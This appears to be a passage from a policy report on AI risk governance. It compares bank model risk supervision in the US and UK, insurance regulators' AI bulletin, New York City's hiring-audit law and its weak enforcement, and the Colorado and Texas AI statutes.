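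On balance, the objection is right about what a buyer can learn from the certificate alone. The certificate is decent evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI risk and will have to explain a serious failure at the next audit, but it is poor evidence that the assistant will read a self-employed applicant's tax return correctly. The lender would do well to ask its supplier for the scope and the statement of applicability, and to test the assistant on its own 200 closed files whatever those documents show.

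## Banks: model risk management under a supervisor

A bank supervisor can examine any model the bank uses, whereas an ISO certifier audits only the companies that hire it, within the scope they choose. American supervisors have written about banks' models since at least 1997. As a result, many large banks had inventories, independent testers and limits on use long before NIST published anything about AI. Among industries that use models in their own work, banking is the clearest case of one that runs controls (level 4) and has an outsider check them (level 5).

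### Where the American guidance came from

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin on credit scoring in 1997 and one on model validation in 2000. Meanwhile, banks began using models for much more than scoring borrowers. New capital rules let some of the largest banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, provided they validated the models.

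In April 2011 the two main bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's letter number. It replaced the OCC's 2000 bulletin and extended the advice from validation to every stage of a model's life. The regulators cited their experience over the previous several years, which included the financial crisis. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

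The regulators had two kinds of failure in mind. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a coding mistake or a poor method. A sound model can also do damage when a bank uses it for something it wasn't built for, such as judging self-employed borrowers by a score built on salaried ones.

A bank was to keep one inventory of all its models, including those under development or recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations.

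Validators were to have no role in building or using the model and no stake in the result. The bank was to review every model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

Senior managers reported regularly to the board on the bank's model risk, and internal auditors checked that the validators were doing their job. The regulators also suggested that a pattern of validations leading the bank to change a model, or its use, would be evidence that validators had real influence. Fifteen years later, Neely recommended a similar question to companies, about when a review last changed a deployment decision.

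The Federal Reserve and OCC did not trust a model's users to check it, noting that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on volume will complain about a scoring model that rejects too many applicants, but will probably keep quiet about one that accepts too many.

### How examiners enforce guidance that is not law

Guidance describes what examiners regard as safe practice, though it does not bind banks. Examiners visit small banks every year or so and work at the largest ones more or less permanently. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a bank's main credit model can record this as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix. A poor record can lower the bank's management rating, and a low rating can raise its insurance premiums and hold up a merger. In serious cases, the law lets regulators order changes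 or impose fines for unsafe or unsound practices.

In 2021, regulators limited the enforcement of guidance with a rule that examiners may not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The 2026 guidance cites that rule in a similar sentence, so the sentence is less of a change than it appears.

Examination findings are confidential, which limits what outsiders can learn about banks' practices, including how complete or up to date their model inventories are. The public sees mainly formal orders, few of which concern models.

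The best-known case is JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. In January of that year, the unit that made the trades switched to a new model of how much it could lose in a day, which cut its reported risk by about half. According to the bank's investigation, staff ran the model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average. The bank's model review group had approved the model. In January 2013 the OCC cited inadequate model risk management, among other failings, in an order against the bank. That September four regulators imposed penalties of about $920 million, mostly for poor oversight and reporting of the trades.

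The guidance was less than a year old when JPMorgan switched models. The bank already had the validators the guidance called for, but they did not stop the new model. A Senate investigation also criticized the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to question a model that reduced the reported risk so much. Supervisors forced the bank to fix the problems only after it had lost the money.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

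The OCC acted first, telling community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the other documents they withdrew, including the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's examiner handbook on model risk management. It also notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance.

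| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model and on practical constraints |
| Validators | People who did not build or use the model and have no stake in the result | Objective experts, but the rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
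| Use before validation | When data are lacking or there is a similar obstacle, with extra controls | Also when the business need is urgent, with extra controls |
| Board of directors | Approves policies, directly or through delegates, and receives regular reports | No specific duties |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including losses, bad decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

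Some of this is sensible, because a full annual review of a simple, unchanged model takes time that validators could spend on a new one. But a validator who wants to delay a launch has lost some support. The 2011 text supported the validator unless validation was infeasible, whereas a business manager can now reply that the need is urgent.

The threshold makes the biggest difference to the number of banks affected. Fewer than 100 of more than 4,000 American banks have over $30 billion in assets, although they hold most of the industry's assets.

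Examiners may also find it harder to press their concerns. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticizing banks. It is too early to know whether banks have cut back their validation teams in response to these changes.

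### Generative AI and agents

Generative AI never fitted the American definition of a model well. The 2011 guidance covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a footnote added only that banks should also control more qualitative tools rigorously. A bank could therefore argue either way about whether software that writes memos counted as a model. The 2026 guidance resolved this by excluding generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

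Examiners ask about these systems anyway. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that AI had become a subject of routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the questions had become more pointed by October. Its unnamed sources said that the three agencies were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

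In November the OCC gave its examiners a written framework, mainly for generative and agentic AI. Examiners are to consider what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the software, and how closely people oversee it, more than how technically sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but banks can learn from it what examiners are likely to ask.

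A careful examiner would not consider the hypothetical lender's assistant low-risk, though the OCC's example might make it look like a low-risk drafting tool. The memo records why the lender refused a loan, and American law entitles refused applicants to the actual reasons.

If the lender has a state charter, a state examiner will also ask the questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations. If examiners use these materials, they may reach more small banks than anything the federal agencies have done.

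People disagree about whether examinations without firm rules are enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Federal agencies left agents out of their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The agencies also plan a request for information on AI, which would impose no rules (The Financial Express, 2026, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

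### The British principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles for model risk management in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from weak models. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models, so most small banks are exempt, much as in the United States since April.

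Unlike an American bank, a British bank has to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and British regulators can penalize senior managers personally. The British definition of a model also includes systems with qualitative output, so it would plausibly cover the lender's drafting assistant, which the American guidance excludes.

British regulators have no separate rulebook for AI. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators' Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) says that the Bank of England confirmed this "technology-agnostic" approach in April while continuing to review whether it needs to do more. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had concluded that the regulators were not doing enough, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

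### What British financial firms report

Every two years, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, about AI. The results are self-reported.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, a summary by the trade association techUK, reports that 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework and that more than half had at least nine governance measures for AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding, according to Tech Monitor. A bank can't properly validate a system it only partly understands, and many of the people accountable for these frameworks probably couldn't fully explain the AI they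 covered.

The 2026 survey, published in October, put AI adoption among UK financial firms at 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so differences of a few points mean little.

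In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of good and poor examples drawn partly from its supervisory work. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. These are examples rather than a count, so they can't show how common the problems are. They contrast with the 84% of firms that had named an accountable person two years earlier. Naming someone is level 3, and the FCA was describing failures at level 4.

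### Models that a bank cannot inspect

American regulators have expected banks to validate purchased models since 2011. If the vendor keeps its code secret, they expect the bank to ask for test results and known limitations, vary the inputs to see how the output changes, compare the results with another model, and track how well the model performs on the bank's customers. The bank also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

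This works well enough for the lender's credit score. The lender can wait a year or two and see whether borrowers with low scores defaulted more often. Meanwhile, it can compare the score with one from a credit bureau and watch for early signs such as missed first payments.

Model risk management works less well for a language model that the vendor rents from another company and may replace with little notice. In the 2026 British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the vendor. The 53% is not directly comparable with the third of AI uses that came from third parties in 2024, because the earlier figure covered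 all uses and the later one only the important ones.

The most worrying result in the survey is that 81% relied on vendors' assurances. These firms are supervised and some have validation teams, and American regulators told banks in 2011 not to rely on such assurances alone. Even a large bank has limited power over a technology company that sells to everybody. Three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, so a faulty update could affect many firms at once, and no bank's validators can do much about that. The British government can place critical suppliers under direct supervision, but it had not yet designated any when Addleshaw Goddard reviewed the regime in 2026.

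### Systems without a score to check

Validation depends on comparing predictions with outcomes, but the assistant used by Simons and Broniatowski's simulated lender makes no predictions. Real banks seem to have as much trouble with such systems as the simulated lender did. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose systems. The OCC's 2026 risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), lists validation among the areas where the industry's methods are still developing.

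Validators can create a number where none exists by counting errors, as the lender's analyst does with 200 drafts. If the true error rate were 1.5%, the analyst would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). Finding none therefore rules out error rates much above 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. A lender with 10,000 applications a year could still be filing up to 150 wrong memos annually. The result applies only to the version of the software tested.

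Some older checks also need rethinking. The 2011 guidance told banks to track how often staff overrule a model, since frequent overrides suggest that it is performing badly. With a drafting assistant, a low rate of corrections can be the warning sign. If underwriters correct 8% of drafts in the first month and 1% in the sixth, the software may have improved, or the underwriters may have stopped reading the drafts.

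Model risk management is still useful for generative AI. Banks can easily include these systems in their inventories, have independent testers check them and restrict their use. But banks have no agreed way to decide whether a text-writing system is good enough, whereas they have had decades to agree on one for credit scores.

### Insurance: a later and lighter version

American insurers also have supervisors, but these state regulators turned to AI later. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state can issue as its own. By 2025 about half the states had done so.

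The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, apply to decisions made with AI. Regulators expect insurers to have a written program for AI that covers governance, risk controls, testing and vendors, and may ask to see the documents. Like the 2011 banking guidance, the bulletin adds no new law and works through a supervisor who can ask questions. In 2025 the commissioners began drafting a tool to help examiners decide what to ask.

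The association has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. The share that used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it, was 88% among auto insurers, 70% among home insurers and 58% among life insurers. In the health insurance survey, published in 2025, 84% of 93 companies already used it, and about nine in ten said they had governance principles in line with the association's. Insurers were answering their own regulators, which should discourage them from making up answers. Still, having principles is level 3 at best, and the bulletin is too recent for anyone to have shown that it changed how insurers test their models.

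### How much credit supervision deserves

The argument for supervision is that banks paid people to test models, gave them some authority, and kept doing so for years after the initial interest, which surveys seldom find in other industries. Federal agencies responded similarly to OMB's deadline, but banks face repeated examinations. A supervisor can also adjust its demands to a bank's size more easily than an ordinary law can.

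Critics' first objection is usually cost, though there is little public data on what banks spend. The regulators conceded in 2011 that documentation takes time and effort, and the later relief for smaller banks suggests they accepted that the burden there was too heavy. Skilled people are also scarce. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a global survey, reports that firms regard this shortage as a critical barrier to using AI. Validators come from the same pool of skilled people as developers.

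The claim that supervision slows deployment has less support. Among surveyed British firms, 86% use AI and 80% run agents, so supervision has not kept them from adopting it. It may have held back particular uses. Only 2% give agents a lot of autonomy, which could reflect pressure from supervisors, but ordinary caution with money would produce the same figure.

The complaint about paperwork is stronger. JPMorgan's validators approved a model with an arithmetic error, and the FCA found unclear accountability even though many people in the industry have assigned responsibilities. Examiners can check that a validation report exists more quickly than they can check whether it is right. Even so, an independent tester's report that an examiner may read is harder to fake than the policies most other companies rely on.

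Other industries would also struggle to copy the banks. American banks had fourteen years between the first bulletin on credit scoring and the 2011 guidance, and fifteen more before it was revised. They already employed statisticians and had examiners on site, whereas no equivalent examiner visits an employer that buys hiring software.

Apart from supervision, banks have a reason to test their models because a bad credit model loses them money. An employer whose software rejects good applicants, by contrast, may never find out. But self-interest gives a bank little reason to prevent wrongful refusals, since turning away a reliable borrower loses it only a little profit, even though the borrower may lose a house. The 2026 definition of model risk mentions only financial consequences, so protecting that borrower is left to fair lending law.

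Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of supervision from that of self-interest, but the 2026 change creates an opportunity to do so. Banks with less than $30 billion in assets now have much less reason to fear an examiner's questions about model validation. If they keep their validators anyway, self-interest was probably a large part of why they had them. To find out, researchers would need the confidential examination records or the banks' cooperation.

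## New York City's hiring law: a duty with weak enforcement

Employers have no equivalent of bank examiners, but since July 2023 the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required some in the city to have certain hiring tools audited for race and sex bias. An outside auditor must check the tools every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. No government had previously required such audits of commercial software. Few employers have published a summary, and it is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law and how many it doesn't cover.

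### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and, after two delays, wrote the detailed rules in April 2023. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs based in the city, including remote jobs assigned to an office there.

New York City's law defines an "automated employment decision tool" as software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to give a candidate a score, ranking or other simplified output, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer that uses one must have it audited, publish a summary of the audit on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the tool or the employer. Employers don't have to offer a human review instead, unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

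The main number in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose the invented lender has a Manhattan office and uses software to choose which applicants to interview. The software picks 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If the software only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

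Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The lender could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law requires an outsider to measure what the software does, which AstraZeneca's auditors never did. But it doesn't require anyone to act on the result. An employer can therefore have an outside check (level 5) without any internal control that could stop the tool (level 4).

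Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, job posting or applicant. Rejected applicants cannot sue under this law and can only complain to the city.

### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

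The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

If the lender gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and experience 30%, the law applies. If it uses the same software on the same applicants but changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, and the score can't overrule anything, the law doesn't apply. Few recruiters work with exact weights. One who reads down a ranked list and stops after 20 names is relying heavily on the ranking, whatever weights the hiring policy sets.

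The lender decides this itself. It doesn't have to register the tool or explain its reasoning to the city, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge the decision. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls coverage "highly fact-specific", so even a careful employer may need a lawyer to work out whether the law applies.

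Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, trace the narrow definition to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules, in which vendors asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups often wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Some of the researchers had submitted comments, so they were not neutral about the definition, but they predicted roughly what happened.

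### Checking 391 employers

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for an audit report and a notice. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

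| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law.

The 5% is probably too high for employers in general. The sample of 391 came from a list of 511 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The researchers had also added to the list the 14 employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer, and a random draw would be expected to include about 11 of them. Many of the 18 may therefore have been in the sample because the researchers already knew about their audits.

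However, a missing audit or notice doesn't prove a breach. The employer may use no such tool, or may have correctly decided that its tool is exempt. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, as the law allows, and the students would not have seen it because they didn't apply. Other explanations do suggest a breach. The employer may never have heard of the law, may be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or may have decided not to publish its audit. Some employers may have posted the documents where hardly anyone would look. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing.

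Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

In a later, broader search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audit reports. They found 44 from 31 organizations, some of them software vendors, between July 2023 and early November 2024. These included reports for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection of the reports, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

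### Who did the auditing, and who paid

The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor usually has the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Several said that getting vendors to hand over data was a major obstacle, sometimes because of confidentiality agreements. One said that vendor cooperation was "key" and that the auditing team had to be fairly aggressive to get it.

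Even when auditors got data, it was often poor. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. In the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% of audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% of the impact ratios could still fall below 0.8.

Employers are expected to hire the auditor, but the law also lets vendors commission audits of their own products and lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Vendors had published five of the first 19 audit reports that Wright and colleagues found. Pooling saves money, since one analysis can serve many customers, but it makes the result less informative about any one of them. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue's hiring software that seemed to use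 the same underlying results. An applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

Nobody has published figures on how employers and vendors divided the cost. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had bought audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them, so those employers got no public credit. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths mark, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied did. Employers with bad results are probably less likely to publish.

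The auditors mostly thought the law was well-intentioned but ineffective. Some earned more from advising clients on AI governance than from the audits. One described a client going through something like the stages of grief before accepting that its software had a problem. The law had some effect on such clients, even if nobody outside the company saw it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by no longer using its tools for New York jobs.

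### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

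The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received hardly any. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. It is a weak source, but Timko and Schmidt also describe the volume as extremely low. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and complaining was difficult for those who did. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline (12 calls, according to the blog post). Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

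The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, according to the blog post. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting.

These 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. They were therefore among the employers most likely to comply, and neither the city nor the state had systematically checked the far larger number that published nothing. The department had made little effort to find non-compliance when it told the Comptroller, perhaps correctly, that there was no evidence it was widespread.

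Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The auditors seem more likely to be right, since the department had reviewed those 32 companies from published lists and has agreed to use interviews, software demonstrations and document reviews in future.

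The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, train its staff, get technical help from the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, and it did not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

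The department has since become more active. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The department also enforces many other consumer and labor laws, so these changes do not show that hiring software is a priority. There seems to be no public record of a large fine under Local Law 144.

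### Weak enforcement or a narrow definition

Critics of the law offer two explanations for the low numbers. Employers may be ignoring the law because nobody enforces it, and the definition may be so narrow that the law applies to few of them.

Weak enforcement better explains noncompliance among employers that had accepted that the law applied to them. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The law's definition of a covered tool can't easily explain why the other 12 had none, since their publishers had once treated the tool as covered. The count may somewhat overstate noncompliance, because some renewals were not yet due in early November and some employers may have stopped using the tool. But the clients who bought audits and hid them, and the 17 potential violations at companies that had published audits, also suggest that employers saw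 little risk in breaking the rules.

Lawyers may even have advised employers not to publish their results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Some states have since written a safe harbour into their own AI laws, which protects companies that follow specified steps, but Local Law 144 has none. With only two complaints in two years, not publishing was probably cheaper.

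The definition probably explains more of the silence from everyone else. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is weak evidence, because hundreds of others didn't answer and an employer breaking the law would have reason to give the same reply. The auditors described clients using the "substantially assist" test as a loophole. Their testimony is better evidence, since they lose business when a client is exempt, though that also gives them a reason to want a broader law.

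The narrow definition and weak enforcement also make each other worse. The definition would do less damage if an inspector could ask an employer to prove that its tool falls outside it, much as a bank examiner can ask why a model is missing from the inventory. Stricter enforcement alone, however, would not affect an employer that really does give the score a weight of 30%.

To tell these explanations apart, an inspector would need a random sample of employers in the city that score applicants with software, and the power to see how each one uses the scores. Suppose there were 1,000 such employers and 20 had posted audits. If the inspector found that the law covered only 40 of them, half would have complied, and the law's definition would be the main problem. If it covered 600, only about 3% would have complied, and the city would have an enforcement problem.

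An easier check would be to compare the number of audits that auditors have sold with the number published, which would show how many employers accepted the duty but did not publish the results. The city's tougher approach could also provide a test. If the department starts fining employers while the definition stays the same, and the number of published audits rises sharply, many covered employers must have been ignoring the law. If the number barely moves, the definition is the more likely reason so few audits are published, although some employers might respond to the fines by reducing the weight they give the score.

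The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The study would be a good opportunity to collect this information if the city asks employers how they use the scores as well as whether they have the software.

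## Colorado, Texas and the EU: legal rewards and postponed duties

An employer that publishes a bad audit in New York City gets no legal protection in return. By contrast, a law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to manage its risks, but those that followed a recognized framework could have had a defence if the state sued them. The legislature repealed the law before it took effect. Texas has a weaker version of the defence in force, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI until at least December 2027.

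### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, or were a substantial factor in one. These included decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. A factor was substantial if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. The invented lender could avoid New York City's hiring law by giving its software's score a weight of 30%, but that would not have worked in Colorado, because a score with that weight can still change who gets the job.

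A deployer had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system. It had to run a risk management program, with named staff and processes for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination. It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment described the system's purpose, data and known limits, any such risk, and how the deployer monitored the system in use. The deployer also had to check each year whether the system was discriminating and, if so, tell the attorney general within 90 days.

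The program and the assessments are mostly level 3, while the yearly check is closer to level 4. The attorney general could demand to see the documents, so some companies might also have reached level 5.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a program or assessments if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and showed consumers any suitable assessment the developer had given them. They still owed people reasonable care, notice, an explanation and an appeal. Banks were exempt if examiners already held them to equivalent rules on high-risk AI. The invented lender might not have qualified, since the bank regulators' 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and defines model risk only in financial terms.

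The deployer's program had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the company's size and the systems it used. A company that met this and all its other duties as a deployer would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted the presumption.

The act also offered a separate defence to a company that had broken the law but had discovered and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. The act's requirement for the program itself had used "or". Under a literal reading, a company that followed only NIST's framework would not have had the defence, though a court might have been more lenient.

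The burden of proof was on the company, and it would have been hard to meet because NIST's framework has no pass mark. The defence also worked only against the attorney general, so it would not have protected the company from a rejected borrower who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

### From postponement to repeal

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. After businesses complained that it was complicated and that they were not ready, the legislature moved the date to June 30, 2026 in August 2025, according to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, since updated), by the audit firm BABL AI. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, after a legal challenge.

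On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), so the 2024 act never took effect. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting some of the rules that explain them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law too. But on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a column for the privacy association IAPP, still gave January 1 as the start date.

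### What survives in Colorado

In early December 2026, neither act imposes any duty on a deployer. From January the position is as follows.

| Subject | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and yearly check for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Notice that the company uses AI in the decision | Yes, directly to the consumer where possible | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
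| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, on request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Relief for small deployers | Yes, with conditions | No |
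| Defence for following a framework | Yes, if the company also found and corrected the violation | No |
| Time to correct a violation | No general period | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks correction is possible, until 2030 |

The legislature kept the consumer's rights and dropped the duties that resembled a framework. The duty closest to level 4 is now human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. Review can correct individual decisions, but a lender could reverse 50 wrongful refusals in a year without ever considering whether to stop using the software.

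The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The lender's credit score clearly does. The drafting assistant is probably not covered, because the law excludes tools that a person uses only to summarize or draft information for human review. If underwriters started to decide loans by reading the assistant's drafts, the lender would find it harder to claim the exclusion.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a staff position. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time, which is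 more useful information than New York City has published.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will turn to governance frameworks anyway, to show reasonable care. Some probably will, since people can still sue over discrimination. The new act also voids contract terms that shift a company's own liability for such discrimination to its supplier or customer, which gives a deployer more reason to test what it buys. But following a framework now only helps a company argue in court that it took reasonable care, whereas the 2024 act gave it a defence.

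### Texas

Texas's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly bans a few intentional harms, such as using AI to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to hurt themselves. Evidence that a system disadvantages a group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The law does not require private deployers to have a risk program or an impact assessment.

A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing such as red teaming, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The other three routes don't require a framework.

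The legal protection Texas offers is a weak reason to adopt a framework. A company can get the same protection by testing its system instead. The risk of liability is also small, because a company that doesn't intend to discriminate isn't breaking the discrimination rule. Federally insured banks have even less reason, since those that comply with banking law automatically satisfy that rule.

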